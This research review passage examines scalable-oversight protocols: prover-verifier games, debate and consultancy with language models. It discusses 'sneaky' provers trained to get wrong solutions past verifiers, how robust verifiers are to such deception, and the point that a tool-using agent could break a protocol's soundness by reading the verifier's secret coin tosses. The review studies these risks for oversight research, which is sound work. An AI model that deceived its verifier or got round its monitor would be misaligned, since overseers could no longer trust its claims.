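However, a verifier can also score well by being inconsistent. One that tossed a coin would be wrong in all ten runs on only about one program in a thousand. A verifier that was wrong 80% of the time on some program would still have only an 11% chance of failing all ten runs, although a majority vote over its runs would be wrong more often than a single run.

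This affects the comparison because the trained solo verifier was very consistent, tending to get a program either always right or always wrong. With a prover, each run produced a different conversation, and the verdicts varied more. So the protocols may have scored better partly because they made the verifier less consistent. The share of programs that the verifier gets wrong more than half the time would be a better measure, because it shows where a majority vote would fail.

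A correct program that the verifier always rejects also counts the same as a broken one that it always accepts. As in the graph experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day report no frozen-verifier test.

### Why the verifier rejected too many programs

The solo verifier and the debate verifier were both biased toward rejecting programs before training, and training increased this bias. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the increase to the way expert iteration selects its training data.

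Suppose a verifier judges 100 correct and 100 broken programs, and accepts 30 of the correct ones and 10 of the broken ones. Training keeps only the conversations in which its verdict was right. These are 30 acceptances and 90 rejections, so three quarters of the training examples end in rejection. Training discards the 70 conversations in which the verifier rejected a correct program, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

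This selection can keep the verifier biased, but it doesn't fully explain why the bias grew. The verifier in the example rejected 80% of all programs, but only 75% of its training examples are rejections. If it copied those proportions, it would reject slightly less often than before. The bias may have grown because the fine-tuned model gives the most common answer even more often than that answer appears in the training data. That would fit the solo verifier's tendency to give the same verdict on every run.

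To correct the bias, Hammond and Adam-Day introduced *stabilised* expert iteration. At the start of training, they kept 80% of the verifier's conversations without filtering and replaced the verifier's verdict in each with the true label. They filtered the other 20% as before. The share with replaced verdicts fell steadily to zero during training, and the provers' training did not change.

In the example, replacing the verdicts in 160 of the 200 conversations gives 80 acceptances and 80 rejections. Filtering the other 40 leaves about 6 more acceptances and 18 more rejections. Acceptances then make up 47% of the training examples instead of 25%.

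The new method greatly reduced the drift towards rejection and made the solo verifier much more accurate. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that it helped because it is closer to ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Accuracy under the interactive protocols changed only a little, rising for some and falling for others. The gap between the protocols and the solo verifier must therefore have narrowed, so part of the original 11% advantage came from a poorly trained baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day don't say how much of the advantage remained.

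Both versions of expert iteration need the true label for every program, either to replace the verdict or to decide which conversations to keep, so neither would work unmodified on a task where nobody knows the right answers.

### One bug or every line

Under every protocol, stabilised training reduced the number of cases that the verifier always got wrong, and debate did particularly well. In debate, one prover argues that the program is correct and the other that it is broken. Hammond and Adam-Day think the second prover has the easier job, because it only has to claim that one line contains a bug, while the first has to claim that every line is right.

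The critic's advantage is useful if the bug is real and the verifier checks it. But the critic also has to attack correct programs, and a verifier that doesn't check will accept bugs that don't exist. In one of the published debates, from before training, the program has to choose numbers so that a certain average lies between 3 and 5. The critic offers the numbers 4, 5, 3 and 6 as a possible failure and lists the ten values to be averaged. Their average is 4.4, which is within the limits, so the example doesn't reveal a bug. The verifier still rejected the program, possibly for other reasons, although calculating the average would have shown that this objection was wrong.

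Ordinary expert iteration discards a conversation if a critic persuades the verifier to reject a correct program. Stabilised training can keep that conversation and change the verdict to "accept", so the verifier trains on examples of persuasive but wrong criticism. This probably explains much of the improvement in debate. Before training, the debate verifier tended to get each program either always right or always wrong. After stabilised training, its verdicts on the same program varied more, so some of the improvement may again reflect that inconsistency.

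A more capable verifier might need less of this correction. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that with newer models, debate beats a single assigned advocate only if the judge is capable enough.

The prover arguing for acceptance has the easier case to make in the graph task, because a single renaming is enough to justify acceptance. It has the harder case on code, where it must defend every line while its opponent needs to find only one bug. This difference alone could change how well debate works, even if the models and training were identical.

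### The two experiments side by side

| | Graph task | Code task |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The graphs are isomorphic | The program meets its description |
| Side with short evidence | Acceptance (a renaming) | Rejection (an input that fails) |
| Labels | Certain | Based on tests and planted bugs |
| Messages | Nodes | Up to 150 words of text |
| Prover's advantage | Five graph layers against two | GPT-4o against GPT-4o-mini |
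| Players before training | Networks with random settings | Trained language models |
| Training | Independent PPO | Expert iteration |
| Baseline | Same protocol with a random prover | Verifier trained alone |
| nip | Nearly perfect | Joint best accuracy |
| mnip | No improvement | Joint best accuracy, fewest cases always wrong |
| debate | No improvement | Modest improvement, better worst case after stabilised training |
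| adp (one message from one prover) | No improvement | Modest improvement |
| mac (a helpful or an unhelpful prover) | Not compared | Modest improvement |

In both experiments, interaction with a prover helped, and nip was among the best protocols. This is only slight evidence that rankings carry over, because the two experiments share four protocols, and the best one on graphs would finish in the top two on code half the time by chance.

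The graph and code results differ most for mnip. Its verifier learned nothing useful on graphs but did as well as the nip verifier on code. Perhaps the graph networks, which started from random weights, could not learn to deal with two provers, while GPT-4o-mini could already question two experts. Or a few sentences from a second prover may be more useful than another node.

Theory predicts that mnip helps by letting the verifier cross-examine the two provers. Its success on code is not good evidence for that benefit, because in the published mnip conversations the verifier mostly asks the provers different questions and so has few answers to compare. The second prover may have helped mainly by providing more explanation, which would also fit the finding that nip and mnip had about the same accuracy.

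The improvement in adp may be because a single message on the code task can contain a 150-word explanation of how the program works, instead of just a node or two.

### Separating the possible causes

We can't tell which of these explanations is right, because the task, the models and the training method all changed at once. Two intermediate experiments would make it possible to change them one at a time:

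| Players | Task | Training | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | Graphs | PPO | (already done) |
| Small networks | Graphs | Expert iteration | Training method |
| Language models | Graphs | Expert iteration | Players |
| Language models | Code | Expert iteration | Task (already done) |

If mnip began to help in the second row, its failure on graphs would probably be due to the training method. If it helped only from the third row on, the switch to language models would be the likely reason. If it still failed in the third row, the difference would have to come from the task.

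The order of the changes could affect the answer, since a training method that works for language models may not work for small networks. A second series could therefore use PPO with language models, first on graphs and then on code. The small networks can't do the code task because they can't read the problem descriptions.

The third row would also have to separate the effect of changing the players from the effect of changing their messages. Language models could first exchange only the names of nodes, as the small networks did, and then repeat the experiment with ordinary text. If mnip improved only with text, the richer messages would be the cause. Every row would also need the same two baselines, a solo verifier and an uninformative prover.

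A different experiment could test the asymmetry between accepting and rejecting by reversing the claim while keeping the graphs, players and training the same. The verifier would have to decide whether two graphs are *not* isomorphic or, on code, whether a program contains a bug. In nip, the single prover would then argue that a bug exists, which it could support with one failing input. If this reversal changed the ranking of the protocols in both tasks, the form of the claim would matter more than whether it concerned graphs or programs.

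In their 2025 conference slides, Hammond and Adam-Day say they plan to test new training algorithms, tasks and protocols, and the effects of scale. The project has since uploaded models to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The file names suggest that it trained provers based on Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model, for nip and debate on the code task. The names also include DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Such an experiment would keep the task the same but change both the model and the training method, so either change could explain a different ranking of the protocols.

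## Language models given graph problems directly

Two papers from 2026 cover parts of the missing experiment with language models on graphs, but neither trains a prover and a verifier together. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) has language models judge on their own whether two graphs are isomorphic. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the provers and an ordinary computer program to check their claims.

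### Language models as judges

Thushalika and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini (the verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones existed by late 2026. Each model judged 400 non-isomorphic pairs of graphs with 8 to 15 nodes. It also judged 400 isomorphic pairs, each a random graph with 5 to 20 nodes and a copy with the node names shuffled.

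The models received the graphs as text in one of three formats. An edge list names the two ends of each edge, as in "0-1, 0-3". An edge index puts the first ends in one list and the second ends in another. An adjacency matrix is a grid with a 1 wherever two nodes are joined and a 0 elsewhere. A short prompt contained only the question of whether the graphs were isomorphic. A longer one included a definition of isomorphism, an explanation that node names are arbitrary, and suggestions of features to compare.

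The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of pair:

| Model | Format | Non-isomorphic, short prompt | Shuffled copy, short prompt | Non-isomorphic, long prompt | Shuffled copy, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Edge list | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Edge index | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Matrix | 100.0 | 0.5 | 91.5 | 18.0 |
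| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Edge list | 100.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Edge index | 100.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matrix | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Edge list | 98.8 | 11.2 | 99.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Edge index | 99.5 | 6.0 | 98.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Matrix | 97.5 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 |

Scores on non-isomorphic pairs were high, staying between 88% and 100% even on the 100 pairs whose graphs had the same number of nodes, the same number of edges and the same degrees, so that counting could not reveal a difference. However, a program that always answers "not isomorphic" would get all of these pairs right. Gemini came close to doing this, recognising only two of 2,400 shuffled copies across all the prompts and formats.

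Gemini labels almost every pair non-isomorphic, so its overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the mix of pairs in the test. It would score about 50% if half the pairs were isomorphic and about 90% if only a tenth were. Thushalika and colleagues therefore average the accuracy on isomorphic and non-isomorphic pairs. Results on this measure range from 49.8% to 68.7%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

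GPT-4o-mini's improvement with the longer prompt is also smaller than it seems. With the adjacency matrix, it recognised 18% of the shuffled copies, but it also called 34 of the 400 non-isomorphic pairs isomorphic. The published totals imply that at least 30 of these errors were among the 100 pairs with matching degrees, so it called those pairs isomorphic more often than the true copies. The comparison is rough because the two classes differ in graph size. Still, the longer prompt seems to have made GPT-4o-mini answer "isomorphic" more often without helping it tell when that was true.

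Llama had some ability to tell isomorphic pairs from non-isomorphic ones. With the longer prompt and the edge index, it answered "isomorphic" for 39.2% of the copies and only 1.8% of the non-isomorphic pairs. The paper doesn't break down the results by size. A quarter of the copies had five nodes, but even if Llama recognised all of those, it must also have recognised at least 57 larger ones.

### Errors in the opposite direction

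These language models err in the opposite direction from the two-layer graph network. GPT-4o-mini rejects nearly everything, as it tended to do on code, and needs a prover's help to accept a pair. The graph network, at its best, accepts every isomorphic pair and needs help only to reject the hard non-isomorphic ones.

A prover could easily provide that help by sending the renaming, and GPT-4o-mini would then only have to compare the edges. Its accuracy might rise a great deal, but because the model would accept more true claims, whereas the graph network had to learn to reject false ones. Replacing the network with a language model and keeping the same graphs would therefore test a different skill.

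Thushalika and colleagues did not include pairs of identical graphs with identical names. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether shuffling confused the models or whether the models were biased toward answering "non-isomorphic". They also did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the longer prompt allowed only a one-word answer.

Reasoning makes a large difference on other graph problems. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, tested Qwen3-32B on search tasks such as counting the nodes within a given distance. On graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, the majority answer over repeated attempts was right 51% of the time with the model's reasoning mode on and 16% with it off. But most of the reasoning models they tested scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes.

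Stronger models may also depend less on the text format. *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of graph tasks, reports a gap of 7.3 percentage points between the best and worst formats for GPT-4o-mini, and 1.9 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. So the near-total failure on shuffled copies may be specific to older models that answer without working through the problem.

### Language models as provers

Shu and colleagues test what language models can prove when they may write and run code. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, gives an agent (a language model with tools) a true claim and ten minutes to convince a verifier, which is a fixed program that follows an exact protocol. The agent has one attempt, and the ten minutes cover everything from reading the task to the verifier's final check.

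The 100 cases fall into three tiers. The first has six search problems, such as sending as much as possible through a network of pipes, which the agent solves in a single message. The second has six kinds of proof in which the agent must answer random challenges. The third uses tools from real verification work: Lean, which checks mathematical proofs; Dafny, which checks that a program meets its specification; and DRAT, a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

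The table gives the average number of cases that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, solved over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Tier | Cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message solutions | 36 | 25.0 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 0.6 |
| Interactive proofs | 40 | 21.0 ± 2.6 | 9.3 ± 0.6 |
| Lean, Dafny and DRAT | 24 | 16.0 ± 2.0 | 12.3 ± 3.1 |
| Total | 100 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 41.3 ± 2.9 |

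The interactive tier separates the two models most clearly. Seven of its 40 cases concern graph non-isomorphism.

### Seven pairs of large graphs

The non-isomorphism task uses the protocol from the 1980s in which the prover must say which of two graphs the verifier shuffled. Here the verifier sends 24 shuffled graphs at once and accepts only if all 24 answers are right. If the two original graphs were isomorphic, any prover would pass with probability at most 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. But an honest agent whose method identifies each graph correctly 95% of the time also passes only about 29% of the time.

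The graphs have between about 1,000 and 10,800 nodes, far too many to try every renaming. In each pair, every node in both graphs has the same number of neighbours, so neither colour refinement nor a graph network whose nodes all start alike can tell the two graphs apart, as with the hexagon and the two triangles.

An agent has to find some other difference between the two graphs. In the easiest case, one graph consists of two loops of equal, odd length, with each node of one loop joined to its counterpart in the other. The other graph is the same except for a twist that turns the two loops into one. Only the untwisted graph contains a loop with an odd number of nodes. A short program can check this by trying to divide the nodes into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups.

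Four of the cases use a construction that Cai, Fürer and Immerman published in 1992, on which stronger colouring tests also fail. The generator starts with a graph in which every node has three neighbours. It replaces each node with a cluster of ten nodes and each edge with a pair of links, which run either straight or crossed. Renaming the nodes in a cluster can turn a crossed pair into a straight one, but it also switches another pair attached to the same cluster. Renaming can therefore change the number of crossed pairs, but not whether that number is odd or even. In each case, one graph has an odd number of crossed pairs and the other has an even number.

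The agent can't tell which graph a cluster belongs to from that cluster alone, so it has to identify the clusters and work out the parity over the whole graph. In three of these cases, it first has to undo another disguise, such as one that replaces each node with a triangle.

The experimenters know that each pair is non-isomorphic because they can prove it from the way the pair was constructed. This proof replaces the exhaustive search that works for graphs of 11 nodes.

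The verifier's coin tosses must stay secret here too. In Merlin-Bench, the verifier runs as a local service, and the agent that contacts it can run code. The agent is instructed not to look outside its own folder, and the evaluator checks a record of what it did. With tool-using provers, soundness depends on computer security as well as on the mathematics.

### Why true claims fail

A failed case in Merlin-Bench is a true claim that the agent could not prove. This would be a completeness failure in an oversight protocol.

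Some failures had little to do with the mathematics. Shu and colleagues call malformed messages, lost challenges and similar faults "practice errors", and found them in 17.5% of Sol's interactive cases and 45% of Terra's. In several other cases, the agent chose an adequate method but did not complete the proof.

Advice helped Terra when it was specific. Terra solved 9 of the 40 interactive cases with the standard instructions, and 14 with advice on managing time and recording messages. It still solved 9 with a general description of how to approach each kind of problem. It solved 22 with an explanation of how the particular case had been built and a strategy for it.

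The scores depend on the agent software as well as the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 12 interactive cases in DeepSeek's own agent software and 7 in OpenAI's Codex.

Comparisons between models need some care because Shu and colleagues used Sol's results to help select the cases. They kept a case only if Sol could complete it when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and at least one less capable model failed without that help. This removed every case that Sol could not complete even with help, including any that another company's model might have solved. Sol's lead could be partly due to this selection.

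### What happens when a verifier can run code

Shu and colleagues measured how much the tools contribute by removing them on 18 cases from the first tier. Sol's score fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2. The test did not include graph non-isomorphism.

The fall partly reflects the amount of text. Without tools, the models had to read the whole problem and write out the whole answer. One pipe network has 24,704 connections, and the answer has to state the flow through each. The few cases the models still solved were small.

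With tools, the models solved nearly all cases of problems that have known fast algorithms. Sol solved all 18, while Terra and a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, each solved 17.

Other studies have also found that language models do better on ordinary graph problems when they can write code. In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), a language model that could write code made no errors in finding the length of the shortest path between two nodes, however long the path, because it wrote a standard search program. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report accuracy of up to 97.8% on classical problems with ten nodes when models could write code, which they attribute to software libraries that already contain the algorithms. On a set of 70 tasks, language models averaged 61.1% with code and 39.3%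 in text alone, while graph networks trained separately for each task averaged 45.5%.

Access to graph software is a serious problem for anyone who wants to repeat Hammond and Adam-Day's graph experiment with current language models. The task needs a verifier that can't solve it alone, but NetworkX, a widely used Python library, has a function for testing whether two graphs are isomorphic. A language model that can call this function on graphs of 11 nodes needs no prover, and no protocol can improve on its solo accuracy.

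If an experimenter withholds code from the verifier, they must measure how weak the verifier is, and the result depends on incidental choices such as the graph's format. With the same longer prompt, Llama recognised 39.2% of shuffled copies from an edge index and 4.5% from an adjacency matrix. A prover might appear helpful only because the experimenter chose a format that the verifier reads badly.

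Harder graphs, like those in Merlin-Bench, keep the task difficult even with code. The verifier is then weak because it hasn't discovered the trick behind the construction. A hint can remove this weakness, as Terra's rise from 9 to 22 cases suggests. Nobody can calculate in advance how likely a given model is to find the trick without a hint, so this weakness has no firm limit either.

Giving code to the prover alone would create a reliable gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. That gap might resemble a real one if the verifier had no access to the tool, but here the verifier could close it by running the same few lines of code. When a lawyer checks a contract, no program could settle the question for either side.

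Graph isomorphism attracts experimenters because its answers are certain, but any verifier that can run programs can find those answers too. The experimenter keeps an advantage only by knowing something that is hard to work out from the graphs, such as how a generator constructed them.

### From abstract proofs to practical ones

Shu and colleagues also present evidence that skill at their abstract problems carries over to practical verification. Among 11 combinations of model and agent software, those that solved more cases in the first two tiers also tended to solve more in the third. The rank correlation was 0.834, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

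General ability could explain this. A model that is better at programming, following instructions and managing its time will probably do better in all three tiers, even if nothing specific to proofs connects them. The 11 combinations are also not independent, since they include three GPT-5.6 models, two from Anthropic and one DeepSeek model twice.

The individual scores fit this explanation. Sol, Claude 5 Opus and Claude 5 Sonnet took the top three places in both rankings, but in opposite orders:

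| Model | First two tiers (76 cases) | Third tier (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 48 | 14 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 42 | 17 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 34 | 19 |

Among the other eight combinations, the correlation falls to about 0.65. So the abstract tiers distinguish strong models from weaker ones but predict the order of the strongest models poorly. To find a more specific connection, one would have to check whether abstract scores predict practical scores better than a general coding benchmark does.

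The other evidence comes from an experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. An agent wrote a study guide based on records of solved cases from the first two tiers. A new agent read the guide and attempted 48 practical cases, twice the original number. In the control condition, an agent that had seen no records wrote the guide.

| Solver | Source of the guide | Cases solved, three runs |
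|---|---|---|
| Sol | No records | 64.6% ± 5.5 |
| Sol | Sol's records | 72.9% ± 9.6 |
| Terra | No records | 36.1% ± 4.3 |
| Terra | Terra's records | 43.1% ± 1.2 |
| Terra | Sol's records | 51.4% ± 6.4 |

Sol's gain of about eight percentage points, or four cases, is smaller than the standard deviation between its runs with the guide, and three runs per condition are too few to rule out chance. Terra's gain from its own records is slightly smaller but steadier, and most of it came from DRAT, where its average rose from 4.3 to 7.0 of 16 cases. Terra's improvement with Sol's records is the strongest result of the experiment.

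The results on two outside benchmarks were mixed. On AlgoVeri, which requires verified programs, Sol fell from 84.4% to 83.1% with its own guide, while Terra rose from 74.0% to 75.3%. On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, both models gained four points. Shu and colleagues report no measure of spread for these results, so the one-point changes on AlgoVeri may be noise.

It is also unclear whether the useful guides contain ideas about constructing proofs or advice about the ten-minute limit and the verifier's message format, which are the same in all three tiers. Advice about the limit and format was enough to raise Terra's score on the interactive cases from 9 to 14. If it also explains the gains in the practical tier, the gains should be smaller on benchmarks with a different interface, which is roughly what happened.

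Even if the transfer is real, it is between two kinds of proof that can be checked exactly, since Lean and Dafny apply fixed rules just as the graph verifier does. It may not extend to a verifier that has to judge an explanation in ordinary language without such rules.

### True claims and a verifier that can't be persuaded

Every claim in the scored cases of Merlin-Bench is true, so the benchmark measures how well an agent can prove true claims. It provides no evidence about how well anyone can detect deception. An agent could score highly and still try to deceive its verifier if it had a reason to.

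The verifier doesn't learn either. In the non-isomorphism task it only checks whether the answers match the coin tosses, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. The danger in Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments was that a trained verifier might accept bad evidence, and Merlin-Bench has no results on that danger.

Shu and colleagues describe a future version in which the agent would try to prove both a claim and its opposite, such as "isomorphic" and "not isomorphic", and would earn credit only if the verifier accepted exactly one of the proofs. Except with tiny probability, an accepted proof would show which claim is true, so the experimenter wouldn't need to know the answer beforehand. They suggest using this for open mathematical questions.

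That version would remove the need for known answers on problems that have such protocols. It would also give agents a false claim to argue for, but the verifier would still be an exact program, with a mathematical limit already set on how often a false claim could succeed. To learn whether a language model can resist deception about graphs, an experimenter would have to make it the verifier, reward another model for misleading it, and count the false claims it accepts. Thushalika and colleagues had language models judge graphs without a prover, and Shu and colleagues had them prove claims to a program, so neither study had a language model verify claims from a model rewarded for misleading it.

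## Oversight experiments with language models on ordinary tasks

Experiments on school mathematics, exam questions, puzzles and programming test three expectations raised by the toy problems. The first is that training against a deceptive prover makes a verifier robust. The second is that interaction helps most when the verifier is only slightly too weak for the task. The third is that protocols rank the same way on every task as they did on graphs, where nip beat debate, although Hammond and Adam-Day attribute that result mainly to the graph task.

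### Training against a sneaky prover

Language-model verifiers become harder to fool when they train against a deceptive prover, but the evidence for this is weaker than on toy problems, where Anil and colleagues' best verifiers rejected at least 99% of false claims in a frozen-verifier test.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover wrote a step-by-step solution, and a smaller verifier scored how likely it was to be correct. Each round of training had two stages:

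1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover then trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Half the time it had to be "helpful", which meant writing correct solutions with high scores. The other half it had to be "sneaky" and write incorrect solutions with high scores.

In the basic version of the reward, a solution of the wrong kind earns less than one of the right kind, whatever its score. A helpful prover therefore can't gain by persuading the verifier to accept a mistake. The prover sends only one message per problem, as in adp, but the message can contain a complete solution.

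The verifier became more robust with each round, even against types of attack absent from its training. But Kirchner and colleagues tested it with limited optimisation and with attacks fairly close to honest solutions. Their definition of soundness covers only provers from the same model family.

People also judged the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's, even as the verifier became harder to fool. Unlike the verifier, they had not learned from the sneaky prover's earlier attempts. So even when a model verifier is robust, a person reading the same solution may still miss the error.

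The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get answers right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work. They train a *solver* only for correct answers, then keep it fixed. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translators are based on Llama 2 7B and the verifier on Qwen2 1.5B, both small, old models.

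On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator 56.9%, so splitting the work almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. A prover trained in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time. That score may exaggerate the loss of accuracy in the ordinary game, because the prover had to write its proof without any preliminary reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

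A faithful translator also keeps the solver's mistakes. On the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong, the translator presents a wrong answer clearly, and safety depends on the verifier rejecting it. High accuracy relative to the solver is not evidence that the verifier rejects these answers.

The training rounds provide some evidence about robustness because, as in a frozen-verifier test, new translators start from the original model and train against a fixed verifier. The sneaky translator found convincing wrong proofs in both of the first two rounds, but it needed more training steps in the second, so the verifier had become harder to fool.

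The verifier did better in the ordinary game. By the fourth round, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's average score, even after eight passes through the training problems. But a verifier can give wrong solutions a lower average score than correct ones and still accept many of them.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. In one published example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, so the total is 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's solution lists 42 books for the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer 126. The faithful solution had become shorter, but the verifier has to do the missing addition to tell the two apart.

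### How weak the verifier can be

In the graph experiment, the prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but could solve it after learning to interact with the prover. Experiments with language models support the idea that a verifier can be too weak to benefit, but they also show that its ability to solve problems is a poor measure of whether it is too weak.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used existing models without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds least convincing. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. If the verifier reaches no decision within twelve turns, the answer counts as rejected.

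Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. The table compares these answers with all the others on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Prover | Verifier | Test | Share accepted unchanged | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest | Gap (points) |
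|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | +32.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | +34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HLE | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 |

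A gap of zero would mean the verdicts contained no information about which answers were right. The answers Haiku accepted were right more often than the rest on GPQA, but less often on HLE. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

The negative gap could be partly chance. If Sonnet and Haiku answered the same 513 HLE questions as the strongest pair, their gap of −7.1 points is about two standard errors from zero. On the same assumption, the gap of +4.3 points for Opus and Sonnet is less than one standard error from zero, so it is almost uninformative.

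The strongest pair still had a gap of almost 28 points on HLE, so verification is possible on that test. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the strongest models in the study, so its success as a verifier is only weak evidence that a much less capable model could supervise GPT-5.5.

A verifier can also be uninformative because it rejects too many correct answers. Flash-Lite did not accept about 85 of Gemini's GPQA answers, but about 77 of those were correct.

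Repeated sampling provides much of the same information without a verifier. Sedoc and colleagues also asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and trusted only unanimous answers. These covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time. They were more accurate than the answers Haiku accepted, but required eight calls to the model instead of about three. Haiku did catch some errors that the unanimity test missed. When it had to raise at least one challenge before accepting, it withheld acceptance on 8 of the 12 questions where Sonnet's unanimous answer was wrong, but also on 27 where the unanimous answer was right.

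These figures are only indirect evidence about how much interaction helps, because none of the baselines has a verifier judge the prover's answer without questioning the prover. Sedoc and colleagues also assume that the prover honestly defends the answer it considers best, so their results apply to provers that are mistaken and don't show what a deceptive one could do.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines more closely which judges benefit from debate. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. In debate, a critic decides whether it agrees and explains why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, called *open consultancy*, the proposer argues alone. No model has to defend a position it considers false.

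The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself. The last two columns show these rates.

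| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
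| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

A judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't predict whether it benefits from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles but gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for all three successful pairs of judge and critic and for neither of the others. The critic was better at recognising correct and incorrect solutions than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. gpt-oss-20B checked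 the solution much less often when it had a critic.

On graphs, solving the task and judging the claim both mean deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. With a puzzle, a judge that could not have found the rule may still be able to test a proposed rule against the examples. The expectation from the graph experiment is therefore more plausible if "weak" describes a judge's ability to check claims rather than to solve the task. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are only enough to suggest this explanation. The puzzle pairs also used different models from the code pairs, so other differences in capability could have contributed.

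### No fixed ranking of protocols

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared oversight protocols on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. In debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random, and the judge could ask it questions. The judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

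Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because this consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody opposes it. A judge answering the question alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat it when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On tasks where everyone had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

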